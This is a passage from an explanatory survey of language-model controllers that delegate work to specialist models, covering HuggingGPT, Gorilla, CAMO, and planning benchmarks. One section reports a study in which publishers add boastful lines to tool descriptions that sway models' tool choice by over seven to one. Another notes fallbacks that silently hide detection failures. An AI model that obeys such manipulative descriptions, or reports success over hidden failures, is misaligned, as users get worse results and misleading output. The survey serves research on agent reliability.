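If the list is empty, the second line sends the question to another model. Codex would likely include this line because several sample programs in ViperGPT's prompt do the same. One looks for a backpack to the right of a man and, if the detector finds no man, sends the whole question to the question-answering model. Engineers wrote this precaution into the samples, and the language model applies it to new cases.

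Some of these fallbacks hide the failure. For example, the sample program for finding "the man with the hat" returns the entire photograph if the detector finds no man. Software that uses the result receives an image, just as it would after a success.

A partial failure is harder for all three designs to handle because it produces no error message or empty list. If the detector finds four people and misses a fifth who is wearing a hat, each system may well report that two people wear hats instead of three. The step-by-step controller could call a second model to check the count, but nothing in particular would prompt it to.

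### What each design gives up

The hat request also shows what the designs cost in calls to the controller's language model:

| | Plan-first (HuggingGPT) | Step-by-step | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls if the detector works | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Calls if it returns nothing | 5, with a wrong recording | 4 | 1 |
| Steps readable before they run | yes | no | yes, for programmers |
| Loops and conditions | no | yes, through further calls | yes |

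HuggingGPT usually makes *n* + 2 calls for *n* subtasks, so it makes five for these three. The step-by-step count holds only if the controller can match hats to people from the detector's coordinates, without a separate counting step. So step-by-step control does not always take more calls. HuggingGPT saves calls on planning, but on short requests it loses that saving because it chooses each model in a separate call. Chameleon avoids these selection calls because its plan already names the modules, though many of its modules call a language model themselves.

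Step-by-step control requires many controller calls when a request involves many repetitions. If the controller checked each person for a hat separately, a photograph of 40 people would require about 40 calls, each processing a longer conversation than the last. A controller that writes a program needs only one call to produce the loop, though the hat-checking model still runs 40 times. HuggingGPT cannot plan one subtask per person because it writes the plan before the detector has counted the people.

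Another advantage of programs and plans is that a person can read them before anything runs. Lu and colleagues argue that their lists of module names are easier to understand and correct than code, especially for people with little programming experience. This is true of the order of the steps, but the lists omit what each module will receive, so a reader cannot spot mistakes such as searching for the wrong phrase, which would be visible in a VisProg program. With a step-by-step controller, a reviewer can approve each call before it runs but cannot see which calls will follow.

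It is hard to tell from the papers how much these differences matter in practice, because none of them compares the three designs using the same language model, specialist models and requests. The two step-by-step systems have the best means of recovering from an unexpected failure, but they are also the only ones without accuracy figures.

Yang and colleagues point out that developers could combine the designs by using ViperGPT as one of MM-REACT's visual models. Codex would then write the loop over the people in the photograph, and ChatGPT would receive the program's answer before selecting the next step.

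## How does a controller choose among models it knows only by description?

To choose an object detector for a photograph of an airport, a controller would ideally have each available detector's accuracy on similar photographs. It almost never has this information. In HuggingGPT, for example, ChatGPT receives little more than a model's number of likes and a one-sentence description from its publisher. Publishers don't have to test their models before describing them, and those who report a test score may have used very different pictures.

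Newer systems still depend on this kind of information. *SAGE* (Strehlow, Küster and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that receives a fresh list of tools while it runs, with any descriptions their developers supplied. It compares each result with the user's request and can try again if the result isn't useful. This helps with obvious failures, but the controller may well accept a mediocre caption or a list that omits one object.

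### Popularity as a sign of quality

HuggingGPT shortlists models by downloads, which Shen and colleagues take as a rough sign of quality. Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025), in *Model Hubs and Beyond*, tested this assumption on sentiment models, which label a text as positive, negative or neutral. They ran the 500 most downloaded on tweets, product reviews and financial news, then compared each model's rank by downloads with its rank by F1 score. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders match exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The statistically significant correlations ranged from 0.20 to 0.27. On 1,000 new Reddit comments, the correlation was 0.27 for downloads and 0.14 for likes.

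Popularity gives some information about a model's quality, but not much. The study may understate how useful popularity is to a controller. One of its main examples of a popular model that performed badly is german-sentiment-bert, which ranked 12th by downloads and 266th on the easier tweets. The tweets were in English, so the low rank mostly reflects a language mismatch that a controller could have avoided by reading the model's name.

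Most models also have too few likes to be compared by them. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, collected data on 2.67 million public models on Hugging Face. After they removed recent and very small repositories, 967,002 remained, and about 93% of those had fewer than two likes. Among models with two or more likes, downloads and likes had a rank correlation of only 0.36, so a shortlist based on likes could differ a lot from one based on downloads.

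A controller can choose a worse model by giving popularity too much weight. In *Cost-Aware Model Orchestration for LLM-based Systems*, Smirnova, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) installed JARVIS, the released code of HuggingGPT, on a machine with 26 specialist models and recorded its choices. For all 1,000 captioning prompts, JARVIS chose ViT-GPT2, which had 219 likes, over the base version of BLIP, which had 44. BLIP's captions were closer to the reference captions (31.5 against 28.4 out of 100), and it used slightly less energy. The controller mentioned likes in 87% of its explanations for choosing ViT-GPT2.

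Smirnova and colleagues then removed likes and downloads from the prompt. In the detection test, the controller chose the larger of two related object detectors, DETR-101, in over 99% of cases. Its stated reason was that this model generally performs better, although the description contained no such information. The choice was correct, as DETR-101 scored 71.3 and the smaller version 65.0. For captions, the controller usually chose the large version of BLIP, which scored lower than the base version (28.6 against 31.5) and used more energy. It seems to have relied on what it had learned in training about these model families, or on the rule that bigger is better, and neither can replace testing the models.

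### What the descriptions leave out

Kadasi and colleagues also had four people check the descriptions of all 500 sentiment models against Hugging Face's 39-element template. About 68% of the descriptions had no information about the training data, 74% had none about evaluation, and 99% didn't list the uses for which the model was unsuitable. A list of unsuitable uses would help a controller rule out models that only appear to fit.

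In 23% of cases, the checkers also couldn't work out from the descriptions which sentiment each output label stood for. A model might return "Label0" with no indication of whether that meant positive or negative. A controller that chose such a model couldn't interpret its answer, even if the answer was correct.

About 60% of the models had no reported score. Of the rest, roughly 88% scored lower in the researchers' tests than in their own descriptions. These results don't establish Kadasi and colleagues' conclusion that the publishers overstated performance. Most publishers hadn't named their test data, so the researchers used other data from similar fields, and models often do worse on unfamiliar text. Even if publishers reported their scores honestly, those scores may be of little help to a controller in predicting how well a model will handle the user's own text. The average reported F1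 score was 0.74, while the average on the Reddit comments was 0.41.

A detailed description is a much better sign that a model is popular than that it is good. The completeness of a description had a correlation of 0.62 with the model's rank by downloads, but at most 0.23 with its performance. So a controller that sees both a high download count and a thorough description shouldn't treat them as independent evidence that the model is good.

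### How much the wording matters

Because publishers write the descriptions, they can word them to attract a controller. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how well this works. They took 258 requests from a standard tool-calling test, each with one suitable tool, and added an identical copy of each tool. They then edited the copy's description and recorded how often a language model correctly used each version.

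The order of the tools alone had a large effect. When both descriptions were the same, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 used the first tool in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Faghih and colleagues therefore ran every request twice, once with the tools in each order.

The most effective single edit added a sentence claiming that the tool was "the most effective function for this purpose" and should be called whenever possible. GPT-4.1 then used the edited tool in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%, a ratio of more than seven to one. The ratio was similar for Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model from Alibaba. Other edits worked on one model but hardly at all on the other:

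| Edit to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Claim to be most effective, with instruction to call | 7.5 to 1 | 7.8 to 1 |
| "This function is actively maintained." | 4.3 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 |
| "Developed by Google." | 1.4 to 1 | 1.0 to 1 |
| Usage example | 1.1 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
| Several edits combined | 12.2 to 1 | 11.2 to 1 |

Of the ten language models in the study, o4-mini was the most sensitive to the boastful sentence, even though OpenAI designed it for reasoning. It used the edited tool in 87.2% of cases and never used the original.

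These ratios measure how a language model chooses between identical tools, so picking the one with the boastful description did no harm. The experiment doesn't show that a model would choose a boast over an honest description of a more suitable tool. But close choices are common on a model hub, which may offer dozens of object detectors with similar descriptions. The FLAN-T5 line about being "just better at everything" is the same kind of boast, and it fits within the 100 characters that HuggingGPT's released code keeps.

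The wording of a tool's description can also affect whether a language model delegates at all. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) reports how often models called a tool under three versions of its description. On one set of tasks, Microsoft's Phi-4 called it in 45%, 92% or 77% of cases, depending on the version. Qwen3-8B varied less, from 81% to 96%.

Faghih and colleagues doubt that making language models less sensitive to wording would be enough, because a tool's description may not match what the tool does. They propose giving controllers a record of how each tool has performed in the past, collected by a trusted third party or through a shared protocol. The descriptions that HuggingGPT uses don't come with such a record.

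### Gorilla: training a model on the catalogue

HuggingGPT gives ChatGPT a short list of models, so ChatGPT can choose a poor model but can't easily choose one that doesn't exist. A language model that has to name a specialist from memory can make either mistake. In *Gorilla*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried to reduce these errors by training a language model on the model hubs' documentation.

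Patil and colleagues collected 1,645 API calls, each of which loads a particular model, from Hugging Face, Torch Hub and TensorFlow Hub. Hugging Face had about 204,000 models at the time, but many were poorly documented, so they kept only the 20 most downloaded in each category, 925 in all. They then told GPT-4 to write ten requests for each call without mentioning the model's name. They used the resulting pairs of requests and calls to train Gorilla, a version of Meta's LLaMA with seven billion parameters, setting some pairs aside for testing.

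One version of Gorilla was trained to work with a retriever, a search program that finds the most relevant documentation and adds it to the prompt. In training, this version always received the correct document. The retriever was meant to let Gorilla follow changes in the documentation without retraining. In one example, the retrieved document for removing an image's background named a larger network than before, and Gorilla changed its call to match.

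Patil and colleagues scored each answer with a program that converted the generated code into a tree of its parts and looked for a matching call in the database. The function, the source and the model's name had to match, but optional settings did not. An answer was correct if it matched the right entry and an error if it matched another. If it matched nothing, they counted it as a hallucination, a call to an imaginary tool.

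These were the results on Torch Hub, as percentages of calls:

| Language model and documentation | Correct | Wrong model | Nonexistent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, none | 38.7 | 24.7 | 36.6 |
| Gorilla, none | 59.1 | 33.9 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4, found by keyword search | 35.5 | 53.2 | 11.3 |
| Gorilla, found by keyword search | 40.3 | 55.4 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4, correct document supplied | 66.1 | 33.3 | 0.5 |
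| Gorilla, correct document supplied | 67.2 | 32.8 | 0 |

Without documentation, Gorilla was far better than GPT-4, but it may have trained on other requests for the same models, because Patil and colleagues divided the pairs of requests and models, not the models themselves, between training and testing. When both systems received the correct document, the gap almost disappeared. This suggests that Gorilla mainly gained knowledge of the catalogue, which matters less when a controller has a good way to search it.

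Keyword search was a poor way to find the right model's documentation. It made GPT-4 call fewer nonexistent models, but it often supplied the wrong document, and GPT-4 then called a real model that didn't fit. Gorilla did worse with keyword search than with no documentation.

The Hugging Face results are harder to compare. The database covered only a small part of that hub, so a call to a real model outside it would have counted as a hallucination. Patil and colleagues therefore checked only whether the other language models had named the right category, but they required Gorilla to produce the exact call.

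Patil and colleagues also tested whether controllers can choose models by measured performance. They took the Torch Hub models whose documentation included an accuracy figure and added a minimum accuracy to the requests. A user might ask for an image classifier with at least 80% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, which rules out a model with 71.9%. Without documentation, Gorilla met the accuracy requirement in 47.9% of cases and GPT-4 in 43.7%. With the correct document, Gorilla met it in 67.6% and GPT-4 in 59.2%. Publishing a measured score therefore isn't enough, because the controller also has to find it and apply it. The test checked only the call, and nobody ran the chosen models to see how well they did the job.

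### Drexler's map of tasks and services

In 2019, Drexler proposed a different way of matching tasks to services, using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents something, and similar things get similar lists. Each list can be treated as the coordinates of a point. Drexler suggested training one system to place both tasks and services in the same space, so that a task lands near the services suited to it. This method doesn't require a language model to read anything when choosing a service.

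A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For a task *t* and a service *s*, it is

cos(*t*, *s*) = (*t* · *s*) / (|*t*| |*s*|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and the bottom is the product of the two arrows' lengths. The fraction equals 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Suppose that three coordinates stand for images, speech and the need for speed. A request to find objects in a photograph quickly might be (4, 0, 3), which has length 5. The system compares it with three services:

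| Service | Coordinates | Calculation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast object detector | (3, 0, 4) | (12 + 0 + 12) / (5 × 5) | 0.96 |
| Slow object detector | (4, 0, 0) | (16 + 0 + 0) / (5 × 4) | 0.80 |
| Fast speech transcriber | (0, 4, 3) | (0 + 0 + 9) / (5 × 5) | 0.36 |

The system picks the fast detector. Real embeddings have tens to thousands of coordinates, and these seldom have such neat meanings.

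If the coordinates came only from descriptions, errors in the descriptions would also affect this method. A fast detector that missed half the objects could have the same description as a good one, and so the same coordinates and similarity of 0.96. Drexler's proposal avoids this by labelling each link between a task and a service with a measure of performance. He expected that in a well-trained space "the distances between tasks and services will be predictive of performance". Training might then move the poor detector to (1, 2, 2), reducing its similarity to the task to 10/15, or about 0.67.

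The method would also suit a large hub, whereas a prompt holds only a handful of descriptions. Drexler cited a search algorithm that could find 100 close neighbours among more than ten million embeddings in milliseconds, and which Alibaba was already using to recommend products. He wanted the coordinates to cover practical conditions too, such as a limit on delay or use in a setting where errors are dangerous. An engineer could use the same map to choose a model in advance, or a system could consult it while running.

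But Drexler didn't build or test such a map, and making one would require running many services on many tasks and recording the results. A new model has no results, so at first the system would have to place it by its description or test it. A language model can make a guess about an unfamiliar model straight away, and it can take account of a request that resembles nothing in the records.

### Choosing by measured accuracy and cost

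Smirnova and colleagues tested a simpler way of using measurements. They ran all 26 of their models beforehand and recorded each one's average accuracy and energy use. Their method, CAMO, replaces only HuggingGPT's selection stage, so the language model still plans the subtasks and writes the reply.

For each subtask, CAMO first keeps the models of the right type. It estimates how much energy is left under a limit that the user has set for each period, and removes models that would exceed it. If none remain, it waits and tries again. Next, it removes any model that another one beats on both accuracy and energy, and picks the most accurate of those left. (The removal step doesn't affect the choice, since no affordable model can beat the most accurate affordable one on accuracy.)

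The researchers compared CAMO with two baselines, HuggingGPT's usual selection and the version without likes or downloads. Both used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to choose models. Each method handled 100 prompts for each of four tasks:

| Task | Usual selection | Without likes or downloads | Best CAMO setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning images | 28.60 | 28.67 | 31.55 |
| Answering questions about images | 40.62 | 40.62 | 52.54 |
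| Detecting objects | 65.00 | 71.11 | 71.26 |
| Generating images | 34.20 | 34.19 | 35.10 |

The scores use different scales. For example, the caption and answer scores measure how much of the wording overlaps with a reference text, so 52.54 doesn't mean that 52.54% of the answers were correct.

Smirnova and colleagues report that CAMO improves accuracy over HuggingGPT's usual selection by 0.90 to 11.92 percentage points. Their second baseline simply hides the models' likes and downloads. On object detection, this achieved almost the whole gain, and CAMO added only 0.15 points, but on questions about images it made no difference, and CAMO gained 11.92 points. With only 100 prompts per task, the size of the smaller gains is uncertain.

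The energy figures depend on the limit. With a limit of 100 joules per period, CAMO's accuracy per joule on captioning was 54% higher than that of HuggingGPT's usual selection, because it wrote better captions and used 12.5 joules per request instead of 17.6. Accuracy per joule rose 18.4% for questions about images and 14.4% for object detection. For image generation, gaining the extra 0.90 points raised energy use from 193 joules to 432.

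CAMO was also much faster, taking 7.2 milliseconds to choose a model because it only had to look up and compare numbers. GPT-4o-mini took an average of 4.51 seconds and processed about 2,081 tokens per choice. CAMO's time doesn't include testing the models beforehand, which is manageable for 26 models but not for the 2.67 million on Hugging Face.

The comparison also favours CAMO because Smirnova and colleagues measured the models on the same datasets from which they drew the test prompts. CAMO's accuracy figures therefore came from inputs that closely resembled the test prompts, but a user's own photographs might be quite different. CAMO also uses one average per model, so it can't account for a model being better on blurry pictures or long questions. With a fixed energy budget, it picks the same model for every request of a given type, which is close to the static matching an engineer would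 do after running a benchmark. The researchers plan to add figures for different kinds of request, which would bring CAMO nearer to Drexler's map.

Better model selection can't correct a bad plan, because CAMO would pick a good model even for an unnecessary subtask. When Smirnova and colleagues gave JARVIS 5,000 object-detection prompts, it added an unnecessary question-answering subtask in 99.2% of cases, and its detection score on those prompts was 20.1. It planned detection alone for only 0.7% of the prompts, about 35, and scored 68.2 on them. These prompts may have been easier, so the extra subtask may not explain the whole gap.

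## How often do these systems plan and finish a task correctly?

In 2023, HuggingGPT running on GPT-3.5 satisfied human judges on about 63% of test requests. GPT-4 planned better than GPT-3.5 in a separate test, but its plans were correct for only 41% of sequential requests and 58% of more complicated ones. OpenAI has since replaced both models, and the two tests measured different things, so none of these percentages is a general success rate for controllers.

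### HuggingGPT's tests in 2023

Shen and colleagues tested planning separately because every later step depends on the plan. They collected 3,497 requests and sorted them by the shape of the plan. Of these, 1,450 needed a single task, 1,917 needed a sequence of tasks, and 130 needed a graph, in which one task can depend on several others.

They scored most plans by comparing them with a reference plan. Suppose a user wants to hear a description of a photograph. The reference plan has two tasks, captioning and speech, but the controller plans object detection, captioning and speech. Its precision is 2/3, because two of its three tasks are in the reference, and its recall is 1, because it missed neither of them. The F1 score combines the two:

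F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × (2/3) × 1 / (5/3) = 0.8

F1 ignores order, so a plan that ran the speech model before the captioning model would get a perfect score. For sequences, the researchers also used edit distance, which counts the additions, removals and replacements needed to turn the plan into the reference. They scaled it from 0, a perfect match, to 1, the worst score. In the example, removing one task out of three gives 0.33.

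A graph is harder to score because several different plans may be right. For these requests, GPT-4 judged the plan. It received the request, the plan, and some examples of good and bad plans, and answered yes or no. Shen and colleagues warn that its judgements are not always correct.

On this large set, GPT-3.5 planned 52.62% of the single-task requests correctly. On sequences, GPT-3.5 had an F1 score of 51.92% and an edit distance of 0.54, and GPT-4 approved 50.48% of GPT-3.5's graphs. But GPT-4 had also written the reference plans, so these scores mostly measure how often GPT-3.5 agreed with GPT-4. The references may also not have been very reliable. In a further experiment with different sample requests in the prompt, GPT-4's own plans matched the reference for at most 67.52% of single-task requests. GPT-4 presumably wrote those references too, since the only other set had no single-task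 requests.

That other set consisted of 46 complex requests for which experts wrote the plans:

| Language model | Sequential plans correct | Edit distance | Graph plans correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7b | 0% | 0.96 | 4.17% |
| Vicuna-7b | 7.45% | 0.89 | 10.12% |
| GPT-3.5 | 18.18% | 0.76 | 20.83% |
| GPT-4 | 41.36% | 0.61 | 58.33% |

Alpaca and Vicuna, both small open models, were nearly useless as planners on this test. The expert labels make it the better test, but it had only 24 sequential requests and 22 graph requests. With so few graph requests, chance could move GPT-4's graph score by about 20 points in either direction. Its lead over GPT-3.5 on graphs is probably too large to be due to chance.

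Neither set tested whether the controller gave each task the right arguments, or inputs, so a plan to caption the wrong photograph would count as correct. HuggingGPT made this kind of mistake in the conversation about giraffes and zebras.

The human evaluation covered the whole system. Shen and colleagues picked three to five tasks at a time from Hugging Face's list and wrote requests that combined them, 130 in all. Three experts then judged whether each plan and each choice of model could run, whether it was a reasonable response to the request, and whether the final result satisfied the user:

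| Language model | Plan could run | Plan reasonable | Model choice reasonable | Request satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-13b | 51.04% | 32.17% | not reported | 6.92% |
| Vicuna-13b | 79.41% | 58.41% | not reported | 15.64% |
| GPT-3.5 | 91.22% | 78.47% | 84.29% | 63.08% |

GPT-3.5 scored far higher here than on the expert-labelled set, where about a fifth of its plans were correct. This is probably because the judges could accept any reasonable plan, while the other test compared plans with one expert's answer. The requests were also easier in one respect, because the researchers built them from tasks they knew the system could handle. Ordinary users would sometimes ask for things no specialist model could do.

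### How errors compound

A request can fail at any stage, so the success rate of the whole system is lower than that of its parts. If a reasonable plan and a reasonable choice of models are both necessary, and one is no more likely when the other is present, their rates multiply:

0.7847 × 0.8429 ≈ 0.66

This is close to the 63.08% that the judges observed. The gap would mean that the specialist models and the final reply succeeded about 95% of the time.

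The calculation assumes that planning and selection fail independently, which may be wrong. A vague request could easily cause both a bad plan and a bad choice of model. Both stages would succeed for 78% of requests if their failures overlapped as much as possible, and for 63% if they never overlapped. The observed rate is compatible with any figure in this range, because failures in later stages could account for the difference. The close match with 66% therefore does not show that the failures were independent.

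Longer plans make the problem worse. If each of *n* necessary steps succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the whole request succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. With six steps at 95% each, this is

0.95⁶ ≈ 0.735

so more than a quarter of requests fail even though each step is fairly reliable. At 90% per step, the result is 53%. For 95% of six-step requests to succeed, each step would have to work about 99.1% of the time.

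However, some results don't depend on every step. In the six-subtask example about the girl reading a book, the spoken description depends on only four subtasks: finding the pose, drawing the picture, captioning it and producing the speech. If each of these succeeded 95% of the time, the recording would succeed 81% of the time. If the object detector failed, the written reply would lose some detail but the recording would be unaffected.

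### Tests built for plans with several models

In *TaskBench*, Shen, Song and colleagues (2023) started with reference plans and generated requests to match, so they didn't need a language model to solve each request. They drew a tool graph, in which each point is a tool and a link joins two tools if one can follow the other. For AI models, this means that the first produces the kind of data that the second accepts. A program picked a small part of the graph, and GPT-4 wrote a request that those tools would fulfil.

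GPT-4 also filled in the arguments, so the reference answers still had errors. People checked 148 examples and found mistakes in 18, or about 12%. Some requests lacked necessary information, and some reference answers linked the tools in the wrong order.

TaskBench scores the tools, the links between them and the arguments separately. These are F1 scores, as percentages:

| Set of tools | Language model | Tools | Links | Argument names | Argument names and values |
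|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 kinds of Hugging Face model | GPT-3.5 | 69.5 | 33.4 | 55.9 | 36.3 |
| 23 kinds of Hugging Face model | GPT-4 | 81.5 | 54.7 | 77.3 | 60.9 |
| 40 multimedia tools | GPT-4 | 90.9 | 69.3 | 87.1 | 72.3 |
| 40 everyday services | GPT-4 | 96.9 | 80.5 | 97.0 | 71.1 |

GPT-4 was much better at naming the right tools than at connecting them or supplying their inputs. HuggingGPT's earlier tests did not check inputs, so they left out one of the harder parts of planning. The Hugging Face set was the hardest for GPT-4, although it had the fewest tools. This may be because its tools overlap. For example, a captioning model, a classifier and a question-answering model can all help to identify an animal.

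TaskBench also provides a check on the compounding calculation. The second column below gives the share of GPT-4's plans in which every tool and link was right. The third takes GPT-4's success rate on one-tool plans and raises it to the power of the number of tools:

| Tools in the plan | Whole plan correct | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| 2 | 84.5% | 92.5% |
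| 3 | 60.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 54.4% | 85.5% |
| 6 | 39.3% | 79.1% |
| 8 | 25.0% | 73.1% |
| 10 | 31.3% | 67.6% |

GPT-4's accuracy fell much faster than the simple formula predicts. A one-tool plan has no links between tools to get wrong, so its success rate poorly predicts how hard each step of a longer plan is. Longer plans are also more likely to have errors in the reference plan, or valid alternatives that an exact comparison rejects. The rise at ten tools is probably noise, since only 64 requests were that long.

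TaskBench never runs the plans, and its requests refer to files such as "example.jpg" that do not exist. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2024) built *m&m's*, a test with real inputs and 33 working tools: 13 AI models, 11 image-processing functions and nine public services. They generated 4,427 pairs of requests and plans and kept the 1,565 that three people all judged correct. They then chose a balanced subset of 882, most of which need three tools.

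They used this set to compare the designs of 2022 and 2023 under the same conditions, which the original papers had not done. GPT-4 chose the right tools in the right order for 70.6% of requests when it wrote the whole plan first, and for 61.7% when it planned one step at a time. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 59.6% and 19.3%. Step-by-step planning also got worse more quickly as requests needed more tools. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.3% with one tool to 57.1% with three, compared with a fall from 78.6% to 67.4% when it wrote the whole plan first.

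In the step-by-step runs, models often ended the plan after a message that one step had succeeded, even if the request was unfinished. A better prompt might reduce this. The test also gave step-by-step planning little chance to help, because every request had a fixed sequence of tools, whatever the earlier steps returned. It therefore does not show how the designs would compare when a detector unexpectedly returns an empty list.

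Most models chose tools about equally well whether they wrote their plans in JSON or Python, but the Python plans failed more often when run, commonly because they did not extract a tool's output correctly. Nearly 98% of GPT-4's JSON plans ran without an error, but when people judged the final results on 85 requests, they accepted only 70%. They accepted 61% with Python and 49% with step-by-step planning. Ma and colleagues had selected these 85 requests partly because the tools gave reasonable results on them, so the rates for ordinary requests could be lower.

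All these scores may be too low, because a plan can differ from the reference and still be good. Ma and colleagues tested this by listing acceptable alternatives. Counting those as correct raised GPT-4's accuracy on whole plans by only 1.8 points, so most of its mismatches were probably real errors. Strict matching had a larger effect on argument scores. GPT-4's accuracy fell to about 15% when every argument value also had to match exactly, but rose to between 41% and 43% when different wording with the required content was acceptable.

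### What checking and retrying gains

Ma and colleagues also measured how much a controller gains from checking its plan and trying again. One program checked only that the plan had a readable format. A second checked that each tool existed, accepted the previous tool's output and had the right argument names. If it found a mistake, it sent the language model an error message, and the model could revise the plan.

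| Language model | Plans that ran, format check only | Plans that ran, both checks | Change in tool F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 31.5% | 71.3% | −0.4 points |
| Gemini Pro | 77.3% | 90.6% | +1.2 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 89.5% | 96.2% | −0.7 points |
| GPT-4 | 97.7% | 98.9% | −0.6 points |
| GPT-4o | 96.4% | 99.0% | −0.2 points |

The second check helped weaker models a lot, but the GPT-4 models had few such mistakes to fix. The check barely improved tool choice, because an unsuitable tool can still exist and accept the right kind of input. Models sometimes replaced correct tools while fixing an error elsewhere in the plan.

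Running the tools and returning their outputs or error messages had a similar effect. Compared with the format check alone, the share of plans that ran rose by 7.3 points for GPT-3.5 and fell by 1.3 points for GPT-4. GPT-3.5's tool F1 fell by 2.8 points. In the human evaluation, people accepted 64% of GPT-4's results with every kind of feedback and 70% with the format check alone. The sample was too small to conclude that feedback did harm, but there was no sign of a benefit. In an automatic comparison, some weaker models' final results scored at least ten points higher with feedback.

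Retrying can only fix detected errors, and in VisProg a person had to detect them. Suppose again that six steps each succeed 95% of the time, and that the controller can retry a failed step once with the same chance of success. If it detects every failure, the request succeeds 98.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% without retries. If it detects only half of them, the rate is 85%.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

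Newer language models can handle much larger collections of tools, but they still have trouble with failures that produce no error message. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 327 questions about a simulated shop, with 1,665 tools for looking up information. The models cannot see the whole list of tools, so they have to search it by describing the information they have, the information they want, or both. Every question needs at least five different tool calls, and a typical attempt takes about 25 turns.

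OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 51.90% of the questions correctly, and most of the ten models got fewer than two-thirds right. These scores are not comparable with GPT-4's 41% and 58% from 2023, because the newer test requires a correct final answer after a long search, while the older one required only a list of task types. Most of the newer test's tools are simple database lookups, so it measures planning and recovery more than the use of specialist AI models.

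Liu and colleagues then disabled some of the useful tools by replacing them, always leaving at least one way to reach the answer. Some replacements returned an error message. Others returned nonsense, such as a refund status of "tuna", or did a related job, such as reporting the status of an order instead of a refund. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to about 30% when only one route remained, and to 11.36% when that route was the longest. Models had particular trouble when nothing explicitly signalled a failure. The ability to replan, which HuggingGPT lacked, helps little if the controller doesn't recognise that a tool has failed.

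Connecting the steps also remains difficult. *M³-Bench* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested models that can process images themselves on tasks that require several of 232 tools, and found persistent errors in the tool arguments and the structure of the plans. TaskBench measured the same two weaknesses in GPT-4. *OrchBench* (2026), which simulates plans that divide work among several AI agents, reports that success depends less on the number of agents than on passing information intact from one task to the next. Extra agents help when one model has too much text to process, but as their number grows, the benefit shrinks and coordination failures appear.

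A controller must also decide whether to delegate at all. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight models from 2026 on 166 office-style tasks. The main model could do the work itself or give parts of it to sub-agents, which are language models with their own instructions, tools and working memory. Annotators judged that 89 tasks called for delegation and 77 did not.

The best score on the test's overall index was 24.6%, from the open model GLM-5.3. The index multiplies two scores. The first is an F1 score for how well the model's delegation matched the annotators' plan. The second compares the model's success, speed and cost with those of the same model working alone, where 50% means no difference. The index is therefore not the percentage of tasks completed. A model that matched the annotators' plan perfectly but gained nothing by delegating would score 50%. If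 delegating made no difference, a score of 24.6% would correspond to an F1 score of about 49%. Some of the mismatch may be reasonable disagreement, since the annotators favoured plans that ran many subtasks in parallel.

Compared with working alone, delegation made most of the open models more successful and faster, though usually at a higher cost. It made the two closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, less successful, slower and more expensive. Looking at individual cases, Ding and colleagues found that delegation helped when it kept long search results out of the main model's memory or let independent subtasks run at the same time. It raised the cost without helping when the main model could easily have done the work itself or gave the same work to more than one sub-agent.

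## What do controllers call now that general models can see and hear?

Controllers now mostly call other language models. The controllers that researchers trained in 2025 and 2026 pass hard questions to larger general models, and some also use web search and programs that run code. They rarely use the captioning, detection and speech models that HuggingGPT relied on, because general models can now do much of that work.

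### Which specialists have general models replaced?

HuggingGPT needed separate models for captions, questions about images, and speech. Single models such as GPT-4o and GPT-Realtime-2 can now handle all of these.

Controllers now send images to general models too. In *SciOrch*, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained a controller to answer multiple-choice science questions, many of them about figures. One question was about RefineNovo, a model that works out the order of amino acids in a short piece of protein. The controller told Gemini-2.5-Pro, a general model from Google, to look at only one diagram and list the mechanisms it showed for RefineNovo. Gemini listed two. A captioning model like the one HuggingGPT used would have returned a sentence about the whole picture.

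SciOrch's controller is a version of Qwen3-VL-8B, a small Alibaba model for images and text. It can process images itself, but it delegates because other models are better at the task. On its own, Qwen3-VL-8B got only 27.52% of the test questions right, while Google's Gemini-3-Pro got 52.92%. Shen and colleagues gave the same reason for delegating in 2023, but the better model was usually a specialist then, while in SciOrch it is a larger general model.

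*E³-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that still has separate tools for images and sound. Its workers are language models that can call an image tool to answer questions about pictures and a file reader to transcribe recordings. During training the workers were copies of Qwen2.5-7B, which handles only text, so they needed both tools. But the image tool itself runs a general model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which can also hold a conversation.

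Controllers now call specialists in mathematics and programming less often as well. In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) gave a trained controller access to two mathematics models, a programming model and several general ones. It called the general models 4.6 times per task on average and the three specialists 0.3 times. The specialists were about a year older than GPT-5, the strongest general model in the pool, so the controller might have called newer ones more often.

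### What scientific models still do

Some specialist models produce results that general models don't normally provide. AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Guo and colleagues treat AlphaFold and similar models for materials and chemistry as a separate line of research from their own. They note that systems covering a whole research project, from hypothesis to laboratory test, depend on modules made for a particular field.

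SciOrch doesn't call any scientific prediction models. The RefineNovo question shows why it doesn't need them for such questions. It was about how RefineNovo works, and a general model could find part of the answer in a diagram. A scientist with measurements from an unknown peptide would still need RefineNovo or a similar program to sequence it. High scores on science questions are therefore weak evidence that general models can replace specialist scientific models. The controllers in the other three papers don't call scientific prediction models either, so none of these results shows how well a trained controller would use one.

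### Will specialist models disappear?

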